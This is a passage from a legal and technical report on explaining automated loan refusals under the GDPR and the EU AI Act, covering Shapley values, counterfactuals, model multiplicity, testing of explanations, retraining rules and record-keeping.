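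A list of numbers makes a poor refusal letter, but a sensible justification can still be false. An officer could write that debts of €14,000 are high for an income of €2,100 when the applicant's type of employment had actually caused the ensemble's refusal. That letter would not meet the GDPR's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied". The lender should first establish which factors led to the prediction and then explain why they are a fair reason to refuse a loan.

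A justification must also satisfy the directive's rule, quoted by Górski, that creditworthiness assessments use relevant and accurate information on the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If an agent's program had compared the applicant's debts with those of other people in the same batch, an accurate explanation would show that her result depended partly on their finances, and the lender would then have to defend using that input.

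### The pending cases on Article 86

The CJEU may first interpret Article 86 in case C-806/24, in which the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a consumer over unpaid bills. According to Covington, the consumer argues that Yettel's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86.

*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out 17 questions from the court in Sofia. The court asks whether consumers can learn which algorithm calculates their invoices and which parameters it uses, and whether a judge can review the result. It also asks whether a court can demand the source code and "black box data", and whether the consumer may have to pay part of the costs of the case if the company explained its algorithm only after suing him.

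Article 86 seems a poor fit for this dispute. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which does not include billing. Software that multiplies a monthly fee by the remaining months of a contract, using rules that people wrote, would not be an AI system. The CJEU could therefore answer the questions about Article 86 briefly and decide the rest under consumer law. If it did address the source code, *Dun & Bradstreet* would be an obvious model, because it allows a judge to examine material that can be withheld from the other party.

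The other case, C-245/25, could be more useful for lenders because it concerns an expert's check of an AI-generated result. Smith wrote in May 2026, when both cases were still pending, that they had structural problems besides their timing. Neither seems to have led to a judgment by early December.

### Whether the "procedure" includes the search

The lender's pipeline tried 200 candidate models before it built the ensemble that rejected the applicant. If the "procedure" in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment includes that search, the lender has to explain much more than how the finished model used her data.

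There are good arguments for including it. The CJEU read "logic" broadly enough to cover the use of "personal data and other data" to obtain a result, and the records of the 60,000 past borrowers are such other data. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, as Górski quotes them, the information should also include "how any profile used in the automated decision-making process is built", with any statistics used in the analysis. The lender built its model by searching over 200 candidates. Goodman and Flaxman noted in 2016 that companies might have to disclose their learning algorithms or training data, but left the question open.

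The arguments against explaining the search rely on the court's definition of the procedure as the one applied to use "the personal data of the data subject" to obtain a specific result. The search finished before the applicant applied and, unless she was a past borrower, used none of her data. The lender never used the 188 rejected candidate models to assess her. The court also rejected a description of every step in the decision itself, so it is unlikely to want one of every earlier step. Knowing that one candidate had trees of depth 5 would not help her contest the decision.

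The second view fits the judgment better for the search log. But some choices made in building the model still affect each applicant, and the lender has to explain those when they matter. The applicant should know that the system predicts whether she will fall 90 days behind within one year, and that it learned from past borrowers. If she left her income blank and the pipeline filled it in with the median, that step is part of the procedure applied to her, even though a search selected it.

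The hardest case is one in which a rejected candidate model would have accepted the applicant. Suppose the additive model, which was almost as accurate, gives her a risk of 0.22. She would have an excellent argument for a second look, and the right to an explanation is meant to help people contest decisions. But the lender did not apply that model, and among 200 candidates, at least one will often disagree about a borderline applicant. The judgment probably does not require the lender to tell her about the second prediction. The loan officer who reviews her case should still see it, because it shows that the refusal depended on a narrow choice between models.

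### A letter to one applicant

A letter that meets the requirements of the GDPR and the directive can still be short. The lender could write:

> Our computer system refused your loan application. No member of staff took part in the decision. The system estimated a 31% risk that you would fall 90 days behind on payments within one year, and it refuses applications at 25% or more. It used three things you told us: a monthly income of €2,100 after tax, debts of €14,000 and a permanent job. It compared them with the records of 60,000 past borrowers. Your debts raised the estimate most. With debts of €9,000 and the same income and job, your estimate would have been 24% and the system would have accepted your application. The estimate can be wrong. In our tests, about two in three of the borrowers with the highest estimates repaid their loans. If any of these figures is incorrect, or if you want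 to tell us more about your situation or challenge the decision, you can reply to this letter and a loan officer will review your application.

Listing the three figures lets the applicant notice a typing error, which she could not do if the letter mentioned only "your financial data". If an officer had made the decision, the lender would have to replace the second sentence with an account of what the officer considered and how much the estimate counted.

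The lender can check the sentence about debts of €9,000 by changing that figure and running the whole system again. The statement "Your debts raised the estimate most" is much harder to establish. With the additive model, staff could see this from the curves, but with the ensemble they need a method for dividing one prediction among inputs that interact.

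## Producing an explanation of one decision and testing it

Software for explaining the ensemble can divide a prediction among the inputs, search for a change that would have reversed the decision, or fit a simple model that imitates the ensemble. These methods provide different information, and none covers everything the GDPR requires the lender to explain.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a smaller version of the ensemble that considers only monthly income and the number of recent credit checks (enquiries that lenders have made about the applicant at a credit agency). An applicant with an income of €2,100 and four recent checks has a predicted risk of 0.31, so the system refuses her.

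### Dividing the prediction among the inputs

Shapley values, the best-known form of feature attribution, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The most common software for calculating them is SHAP.

The software needs a reference group, for example 1,000 past applicants. Their average predicted risk, 0.12, serves as the prediction when neither of the applicant's inputs is known. When the software replaces only the group's incomes with hers, the average rises to 0.18. When it replaces only their credit checks with hers, the average is 0.22. When it replaces both, the average is 0.31, which is her own predicted risk.

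Income therefore adds 0.06 if the software inserts it first, and 0.09 if it inserts the credit checks first. The Shapley value of input $j$ is its average addition over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average predicted risk once the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values. The bracket is what $j$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before $j$. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts half:

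$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.18-0.12)+(0.31-0.22)] = 0.075$$

$$\phi_{\text{checks}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(0.22-0.12)+(0.31-0.18)] = 0.115$$

The two values add up to 0.19, the difference between the applicant's risk and the average. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that Shapley values are the only attribution with this property and two others: an absent input gets a value of zero, and an input's value does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

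Despite that uniqueness, the result still depends on a choice. Income adds 0.06 when it is inserted first, and the credit checks add 0.10 when they are inserted first, which makes 0.16. The remaining 0.03 arises only when a low income is combined with many checks, and the formula gives each input half of it. The equal split is a sensible convention, not a fact about the model.

The reference group matters more. If the lender compared the applicant only with people who have her income, inserting her income would change nothing, so income would get 0 and the credit checks would get the whole difference, about 0.13. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which uses Shapley values to find reasons for credit refusals, compares refused applicants with people who passed. It notes that even if the contributions add up perfectly, this doesn't show that the reference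 group was the right one.

An attribution helps the lender explain how it used each piece of the applicant's data. For example, the lender could tell her, "your credit checks raised the estimate most". The attribution does not show what would have changed the decision, because the two contributions do not show how many fewer checks she would have needed. Like the curves of an additive model, it also does not show what causes people to default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this limit for SHAP.

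### Searching for a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a change that would have brought her below the cut-off. If $x$ stands for her data, $f$ for the ensemble and $d$ for a measure of distance, the software looks for altered data $x'$ that solve

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0.25$$

The applicant's risk might fall to 0.24 if she had two credit checks instead of four, or if her income were €2,600. To say which change is smaller, someone has to choose how many euros of income count as much as one credit check.

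The number of possible answers grows quickly with more inputs. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. They also found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision about the same person.

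A counterfactual explanation comes closest to what the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*, but it can omit the input that most influenced the decision. It also does not always give the applicant useful advice. For example, an applicant cannot undo a credit check and can only wait until it is no longer recent.

### Fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one

The third approach trains a readable model on the ensemble's predictions instead of on real repayments. LIME, the best-known tool, does this for one applicant at a time. It invents a few thousand applicants similar to her, asks the ensemble for their predicted risks, and fits a linear model $g$ by minimising

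$$\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2$$

Each $z_i$ is an invented applicant, and $\pi_x(z_i)$ is a weight that increases with $z_i$'s similarity to the real applicant. The result might be that each extra credit check adds 0.03 to the risk and each extra €100 of income subtracts 0.01. Other tools produce rules, such as LORE, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for a nearby acceptance.

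The lender used the ensemble to make its decision, so a rule taken from an imitation of the ensemble may not explain that decision. A rule such as "four or more checks and an income below €2,500 lead to a refusal" is easy to follow and looks like the "principles" that the CJEU wants controllers to explain. But if the imitation gives this applicant a risk of 0.22, which is low enough for acceptance, it cannot explain why the lender refused her.

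LIME is also less reliable than its output suggests. It generates applicants at random, so its explanations for the same person can vary between runs, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns. In a test on artificial data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that Shapley values gave more stable results.

### What an automated pipeline adds

All three methods can explain the transformed columns instead of the original inputs if the pipeline has transformed the data first. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, started with 23 inputs about credit-card customers and had 79 after converting the categories into columns. An automated pipeline or an agent may also create columns that have no name.

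Suppose the pipeline turns the credit checks into three overlapping columns, for the past three, six and twelve months, which contribute 0.040, 0.040 and 0.035. Income, still a single column, contributes 0.075 and ranks first, although the credit checks contribute 0.115 in total. One way to return to the original inputs is to give each the best rank of any of its columns, but income would still rank first in this example. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) used this method for one of the tools they tested in *Equally Good, Yet Different*.

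A better solution is to run the explanation software on the whole pipeline, from the application form to the predicted risk. The software then changes the answers on the form, and the pipeline recalculates every column that depends on them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* similarly replaces whole blocks of related columns at once. This avoids impossible combinations within a block, but a large contribution from the block on existing credit does not show whether a high balance or a low limit caused it.

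Even this does not work for an input that compares the applicant's debts with those of everyone else in the batch, because the software would attribute the whole effect to the applicant's own debts.

When an ensemble combines decision trees with a neural network, fast, exact methods exist for explaining the trees, but the network needs a slower method that uses only inputs and outputs. If the ensemble averages its models' predicted risks, the lender can average the models' Shapley values with the same weights, provided every calculation uses the same reference group and treats unknown inputs the same way. Bordt and colleagues found that two versions of SHAP that treat unknown inputs differently gave different results for the same person. Averaging Shapley values does not work for tools that stack models in layers.

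The lender can calculate the explanation exactly because its full ensemble has only three inputs, which gives eight combinations of known and unknown inputs. With 1,000 reference applicants, the calculation takes 8,000 runs of the whole system. With 20 inputs it would take about a billion runs, so the software would have to rely on a sample. This is a good reason to limit the number of inputs before the search.

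### When a near-equal model reverses the main reason

The runner-up model from the search has almost the same AUC as the two-input ensemble and refuses the same applicant, but for a different main reason.

| | Ensemble | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither input known | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Risk with income known | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Risk with credit checks known | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Risk with both known | 0.31 | 0.30 |
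| Contribution of income | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| Contribution of credit checks | 0.115 | 0.06 |

The reversal holds however the formula splits the joint effect, so the two models do use the data differently. If the ensemble's whole joint effect of 0.03 went to income, income would have 0.09 and the credit checks would still have 0.10. If the runner-up's whole joint effect of 0.02 went to the credit checks, they would have only 0.07 and income would still have 0.11.

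How often models with near-equal scores differ in their most important inputs seems to depend on the AutoML tool. Woźnica and colleagues ran AutoGluon and H2O on 28 datasets and collected the models that scored close to the best. They then looked for the input that was among the most important for the largest number of models. When they included only models with scores very close to the best, nearly all of AutoGluon's models shared at least one important input in most datasets. H2O's models differed far more. Part of that gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers calculated importance in the same way for all AutoGluon models but in several ways for H2O's.

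Their strictest tolerance was 1% of the best score. The lender's full ensemble has an AUC of 0.781, so this tolerance would include every candidate above about 0.773. The best single boosted-tree model qualifies, but the additive model, at 0.772, falls just short.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change the reasons given for a decision. Lin and Wang trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 credit-card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the seed. The AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. The strongest and weakest inputs kept their ranks, but the ranks of others changed. The main reason in a refusal letter may therefore be more stable than the third or fourth. However, these ranks were averages over all customers, and the order for one person could vary more.

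### Whether the applicant may learn about the runner-up

A refused applicant would have good reason to want this information. An explanation that names her credit checks as the main reason describes only one of two models, and the lender had little reason to choose one over the other. If she is not told this, she will probably take the explanation as a fact about her finances.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment probably gives an applicant no right to information about a rejected model, even one that performed almost as well as the chosen model and would have accepted her. The AI Act may offer another basis for taking such models into account. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical documentation must cover accuracy for "specific persons", and that instructions for use must do so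 when appropriate. The paper proposes a conflict ratio, which is the share of almost equally good models that disagree with the majority about one person. If 30 of 100 models would accept an applicant and 70 would refuse her, the ratio is 0.3. Providers would give deployers a tool to calculate the ratio, and a person would review cases where it is high.

The proposal addresses a real problem, since 500 near-equal decision trees failed to agree on about 48% of people in a dataset about criminal defendants. But the legal argument is less certain than the statistics. The Act also mentions groups of persons, and a provider cannot know who will apply, so "specific persons" may just mean particular kinds of people. The information would go to the deployer, not the applicant. The applicant's conflict ratio would be zero because both of the lender's models refuse her, even though their reasons conflict.

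A lender that wants to calculate the ratio should not rely on its search log alone. Frohnapfel and colleagues missed many conflicts when they trained every model on the same data and varied only the settings. Training a few hundred models on resampled data revealed most of the conflicts.

Even if the applicant has no right to the runner-up's figures, the lender can avoid overstating its case. According to the table, her predicted risk would fall below 0.25 in both models if either input were typical of the reference group. With typical credit checks, it would be about 0.18 in the ensemble and 0.23 in the runner-up. With a typical income, it would be about 0.22 in the ensemble and 0.17 in the runner-up. A letter could therefore name both inputs and give a tested change for each, which would help her more than a ranking that depends on the choice of model.

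The position is different if the lender looked at the reasons before it chose the model. If it preferred the ensemble because "credit checks" sounds better in a letter than "low income", it was choosing which explanation to give, and would struggle to justify this under the GDPR's fairness principle.

### How explanations fail

Researchers have long known that explanation methods can disagree. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction by the same boosted-tree model, which had 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large contribution, while an attribution based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input as most important. In another test, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each.

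Their most worrying result came from a model for diagnosing breast cancer, which they trained once on the real diagnoses, where it reached 96% accuracy, and once on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking explanation is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

Explanations can also hide what a model does. SHAP and LIME both run the model on data for artificial people, and a dishonest developer can build a model that treats those people differently from real applicants. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, compare this with carmakers that cheated in emissions tests. Without any such tampering, they used automated searches on 23 datasets to look for accurate models in which a chosen input seemed unimportant. For about a third of the datasets, an ordinary search found no such model within an hour. For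 a similar share, the starting model's most important input was less important in nearly every model that beat it. A search aimed at making inputs seem unimportant failed for only 20 of 92 inputs.

The researchers had no evidence that anyone does this in practice, but an honest lender may do it unintentionally by rerunning its search until the reasons look sensible. An auditor with access to the data can check for this by running a new search and seeing whether the reported contribution is unusual among comparable models.

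Some limits are mathematical and would remain even with perfect software. Suppose the lender's table contains the income stated on the form and the income on the payslip, and the two are equal for every applicant. One model uses only the form income, and another uses only the payslip income. They make identical predictions for every applicant, but an explanation would attribute the first model's predictions entirely to the form and the second's entirely to the payslip. Comparing their predictions for real applicants could not reveal which model the lender has. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could shift attribution between overlapping inputs without making the model less accurate, but they could not shift it away from an input whose information appeared nowhere else.

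This is harmless when the overlapping inputs are two records of the same income, but serious when one is a person's sex or ethnic origin and the other is a stand-in for it, because the attribution may then assign the influence to the stand-in and make the model look neutral. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that methods that use only inputs and outputs can never certify that a model is fair. The lender can inspect the inside of its own models, so it is better placed than an outside auditor, but it still has to compare outcomes between groups.

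### What legal experts thought of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, cite a survey in which only about 20% of explanation methods had been tested in a user study. They asked legal experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a refused loan, and collected nine usable questionnaires and six interviews.

The experts acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank's model, a random forest trained on German credit data, was right in 81.5% of test cases. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE. The researchers also varied whether the refused customer really was a high risk, but this made little difference to the experts' answers.

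The chart of the whole model did worst. The experts found it hard to understand and useless for contesting a decision, since it contained nothing about the customer. They disagreed about the individual SHAP chart. Some thought it would at least show customers where to enquire further, and one remarked that people "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

The counterfactuals did somewhat better, and a small majority of the experts considered them suitable for contesting the decision, partly because customers could check that the bank had recorded their data correctly. But the experts did not think counterfactuals would help anyone check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One called them "great to make a customer happy" and could not see how they would reveal discrimination. The four experts who judged the LORE rules ranged from finding them no help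 at all to understanding them very well.

None of the methods satisfied the whole group. The experts wanted plain text with the charts, and two interviewees wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe the calculation.

Nine experts are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and the study included no ordinary borrowers. The experts judged charts, tables and rules with short descriptions, not finished letters. The results are therefore stronger evidence against sending people the raw output of explanation software than against using that software to prepare a letter.

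### Whether the law needs a true causal account

Bordt and colleagues drew a much harsher conclusion from their own tests. They argued that a bank and a refused customer have opposing interests, so the bank will pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to challenge. Nobody can check that explanation against the true reason, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. An examiner who can query the model directly should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions instead.

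Arguably, the law does not require the single true reason for a decision. European data protection authorities have said that controllers do not necessarily have to provide "a complex explanation of the algorithms used", and the CJEU tied the explanation to contesting the decision. To contest it, the applicant does not need to know why people with many credit checks default more often, or how the formula divides a joint effect of 0.03.

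This reply is convincing within limits. It also answers the point about examiners, because an authority will not investigate every refusal and the applicant cannot question the model herself. But the explanation must still meet a modest standard. If the lender blames her credit checks when the ensemble hardly used them, she will contest the wrong thing. The lender can also still choose among methods, so it should fix its method and reference group before it sees any results.

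The lender should therefore rely mainly on statements that it can check by running the model, and use rankings with more caution.

### A test procedure for the lender

The lender could test its explanations on 500 past refusals before sending the first letter, starting with their fidelity to the model. Contributions that add up to the predicted risk show only that the arithmetic is right. A better test is to change the input that the letter would name and see how the ensemble's prediction responds.

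There are several ways to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and they can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. To illustrate two of these tests, suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.31 from income and two overlapping columns, credit checks in the past three months and credit checks in the past twelve.

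| Input named as the main reason | Risk if only this input is known | Risk if only this input is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the past three months | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Income | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A sufficiency test measures how close the named input alone brings the risk to 0.31, and the recent credit checks score best on it. A comprehensiveness test measures how far the risk falls without the named input. Income scores best on this test, because the twelve-month column makes up for the recent checks when they are removed. If the lender treats the two credit-check columns as a single reason, that reason scores best on both tests, since removing both columns leaves only income and a risk of 0.20.

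Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. For a refusal letter, measuring how much the risk falls without the named input seems more useful, because the applicant wants to know what kept her from being approved.

The lender should also run its tests on a deliberately spoiled copy of the explanation, for example one with the contributions of two inputs swapped. Selbæk and Hammer found that some popular measures give the spoiled version a better score than the original. Any test that does so here is of no use to the lender.

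To test whether an explanation is stable, the lender can explain the same applicant several times with different random samples of reference people. Suppose the gap of 0.04 between her two contributions varies from one reference person to the next with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 25 reference people, the gap has a standard error of 0.02, so chance could occasionally reverse the order of the two contributions. With 1,000, the standard error is about 0.003.

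The lender can then raise her income by €10 and repeat the calculation. If her predicted risk hardly changes but the main reason does, the explanation is faulty. If the risk jumps, the problem lies in the model, which may have a sharp step at that income. This kind of check is useful because it requires knowing only how the two explanations should relate, not which explanation is correct. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) counts how often such relations fail across sets of models that perform almost equally well, with 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality.

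It is useful to compare explanation methods, but agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct, since two methods can share the same mistake. Where they disagree, the letter needs more careful wording. If the Shapley values give the most weight to the credit checks while the nearest counterfactual changes only income, the letter should mention both. The lender can also compare the main reason across ten candidate models that perform almost equally well. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) makes a similar comparison for AutoML, showing how the effect of an input varies between such models. If nine of the ten rank the credit checks first, the letter can fairly call them "the main reason", but if only five do, "one of two important reasons" is better.

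The lender should check every counterfactual before sending the letter by entering the changed figure on the form and running the whole pipeline, so that any column calculated from it changes too. It should also try neighbouring values. If an income of €2,600 leads to acceptance but €2,700 leads to a refusal, it is true but misleading to tell the applicant only that €2,600 would have led to acceptance. Ten runs for each of 3,200 monthly refusals comes to 32,000 runs a month, fewer than the 60,000 the search needed to score each of its loans once.

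The last test has to be done with people. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) distinguishes producing information that could explain a system from explaining it to someone. It suggests judging the result by its effectiveness, efficiency and the reader's satisfaction.

The lender could give 30 people without technical training letters about invented applicants, together with each applicant's true details. Some letters would contain a typing error in the income. The readers would try to find the error, name the main reasons for the refusal and say how they would contest it. The lender would measure effectiveness as the share who succeed and efficiency as the time they take. If 24 of the 30 find the error, the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 95%, so a trial of this size is enough to identify a bad letter but not to determine which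 of two fairly good letters is better.

Reader satisfaction should count least, because readers may be happy with a friendly letter that gives the wrong reason for the decision, and only the earlier tests can detect that error.

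## Keeping records and explanations correct when the pipeline retrains

The lender's documents, notices and tests cover one ensemble, but the lender plans to replace it every month. Regular rebuilding is sensible because a model trained on old loans tends to get worse as the economy and the applicants change. When a statistician refits a scorecard, the inputs and layout usually stay the same and only the points change, so most of the paperwork remains true.

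A new search does not guarantee this continuity. The April search may return a single boosted-tree model instead of an ensemble of 12, and that model may treat blank incomes differently and rely mostly on income instead of debts. Once it goes live, the technical documentation will describe the wrong design, the notice may give the wrong common reason for refusals, and any saved explanations for typical cases will be out of date. Applicants will not notice the change because they will see the same form as before.

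The lender should therefore update the file, the notice and the loan officers' instructions before it switches models. It also has to decide whether the AI Act treats the new model as a new system.

### When a rebuilt model counts as a new system

The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already in service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with requirements such as those on accuracy and oversight, or alter its intended purpose.

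The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires the new assessment even if the current deployer continues to use the system, so building the model in-house does not exempt the lender. But since the lender assesses its own compliance, a monthly reassessment would take only staff time.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, treats routine retraining as one of the unclear cases. In its example, a personnel department regularly retrains a screening model on the latest twelve months of job applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The Act's wording adds to the doubt, because the definition of a substantial modification requires that a change affects compliance, while Recital 128 (European Commission, *Recital 128*) includes changes that "may affect"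 it, such as a new software architecture. Replacing an additive model with an ensemble looks like a change of that kind, but refitting the additive model's curves to newer loans does not.

Schnurr also asks whether lowering a cut-off could be a substantial modification, since this can change a system's risks without changing its code. The lender moves its cut-off whenever its funding costs change, so it faces this question even in months without a new search.

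The Act's concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law. The Commission's guide to that law, the Blue Guide, does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. If authorities apply the same approach to AI, switching to a new model family would require new tests of accuracy, group differences and explanations, but not of the data centre's security. Schnurr recommends that the Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification list changes that do and do not qualify, as the EU's guidance on medical software already does.

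### Changes determined in advance

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go into service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and documented them in advance under point 2(f) of Annex IV.

It is debatable whether the lender's system continues to learn. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The ensemble stays fixed all month, and then a search replaces it, which looks more like a new product than a product that learns. But if the pipeline runs on a schedule and releases its own results, the system as a whole adapts automatically. The law includes the learning condition, although the engineering association VDE leaves it out of its summary of the exemption.

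The lender can also argue that a change the provider planned in the initial assessment falls outside the definition in Article 3(23), whether or not the system learns. This reading need not make Article 43(4) superfluous, since that provision can still confirm that changes nobody makes by hand can count as planned. The lender can prepare for either reading by recording its plan under point 2(f).

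Under the recital, the provider must also have assessed the planned changes. A plan to "use whichever model scores best" would cover every possible result, but the provider would not have assessed any of them. The lender cannot test a model that does not exist yet, but it can set bounds and test whether the pipeline produces acceptable models within them.

| | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
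|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranking personal-loan applicants by their risk of falling 90 days behind within one year | Another product or another definition of default |
| Inputs | Income, debts, employment, "income not stated" | Any other column, including one that an agent invents |
| Model families | Logistic regression, additive models, boosted trees and ensembles of these | Neural networks, tabular foundation models |
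| Training data | The lender's own loans from the past five years | Purchased data |
| Accuracy on fresh loans | AUC of at least 0.770, and predicted defaults within 10% of actual defaults | Anything worse |
| Age groups | Predicted and actual default rates within 3 percentage points in each group | A larger gap |
| Explanations | Pass the lender's tests on 500 refusals | Fail any of them |
| Cut-off | 0.22 to 0.28 | Any other value |

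To assess the plan, the lender could run the pipeline as it would have run in each of the past 24 months. If 22 of the resulting models pass and the tests reject the other two, the lender has evidence that the limits work. It should set the limits against the original assessment, not the previous month's results. A rule that allowed the AUC to fall by 0.003 a month would let it drop from 0.781 to 0.745 in a year without a breach.

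The test loans also need replacing. If the lender uses the same 12,000 loans every month to decide which models to release, it gradually selects models that do well on those loans by chance. Replacement loans become available slowly, because the lender has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower fell behind.

Any monthly search can produce a model that the plan doesn't cover. Suppose the July search runs with a newer version of the tool, which adds a neural network to the ensemble. The lender can keep using the June model while it examines the new one. A change outside the plan is substantial only if it also affects compliance or the system's purpose. But a neural network that the lender never assessed could easily affect how well officers can interpret the predictions, so the lender should expect to do a new assessment.

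Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves work later but requires more testing at the start, and it doesn't protect other software that relies on the scores. In Schnurr's hospital example, a planned update to one system changes the risk scores that a second system uses to set its alarms. The lender would have the same problem if a separate tool set interest rates from the predicted risk.

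### Systems already in use on 2 December 2027

If the lender's system goes into service before 2 December 2027, it may not have to meet the high-risk rules for some time. Under Article 111(2), as amended in 2026, the Act applies to operators of such systems only if, from that date, the systems are "subject to significant changes in their designs".

Summaries describe this test differently. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) refers to systems that are "substantially modified", while Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the relief lasts as long as the design remains unchanged. Recital 177 of the original Act gives some support to Orrick's wording, since it treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A recital of the AI Omnibus uses Cuatrecasas' wording, "remains unchanged", but its next sentences require a "significant"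 change before the duties begin.

The choice of words matters to a lender that rebuilds its model every month, because a planned change cannot be a substantial modification, but Article 111(2) has no exception for planned changes. Even if the two tests are equivalent, an older system may never have had a conformity assessment in which the lender could have planned its changes. The lender therefore cannot safely rely on a plan to keep an old system exempt.

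The AI Omnibus also extends the relief to further units of the same "type and model" as one already in service. This suits a manufacturer that sells identical copies of a product, but a new ensemble with different inputs is not a copy of the old one.

Switching to a new model family or new inputs is probably a significant change in design, but refitting the same kind of model on newer loans probably is not. If each monthly search had a 10% chance of switching to another family, the chance of a year without a switch would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. The lender should therefore prepare to comply from December 2027, unless it restricts the search to one family and a fixed list of inputs. A benefits office has less to gain from freezing its model, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

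### Event logs and how long to keep them

The search log records how the lender built a model. Article 12 of the Act requires another kind of log, which automatically records events while the system is in use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The European Commission must publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

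The purposes of logging under Article 12 of the AI Act do not include explaining a decision to the person affected. A log with the time, the model version and the predicted risk might satisfy Article 12 but would not show why the system refused an applicant.

Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation those rules require. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* page gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). The lender is both provider and deployer, so it needs only one set of logs.

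The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short for a lender. A person refused credit in March could ask for reasons in November, and a lender that deletes its logs after six months would no longer have the records it needs to answer. Keeping the technical documentation for ten years does not solve this, because it describes the system and not the individual applicant.

### What the lender needs to explain an old decision

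To explain a March decision later, the lender has to be able to repeat it exactly, using the 
versions of its software and data from the time of the decision rather than the current ones.

| What to keep | Why the current version is not enough |
|---|---|
| The 12 models, their weights and the cut-off | The new model may give another risk for another reason |
| The data preparation code and the values it learned | A median used to fill in blank incomes changes with the loans |
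| The applicant's answers, as entered and as processed | Without both, nobody can tell a typing error from a value the software filled in |
| The explanation code, its settings and the reference group | Feature attributions depend on whom the software compares her with |
| The versions of all software libraries | An update can change a prediction or an explanation |
| The notice and letter that the applicant received | The wording may have changed since |

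The lender could instead calculate an explanation for each refusal when it is made and store only the result. This requires less data, and nobody can later use the wrong model by accident. But if the lender discovers in May that its explanation software had a fault, it can't correct the March explanations without the March model. Storing both the explanation and the model is safer. A lender that buys its scoring system should require the seller to keep old versions working.

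### The GDPR's limit on storage

The GDPR forbids controllers from keeping data that identify people for longer than the purposes of the processing require. Recital 64 adds that a controller should not keep personal data solely so that it can respond to potential requests. Keeping an applicant's complete record in case she asks for reasons seems to be what the recital describes.

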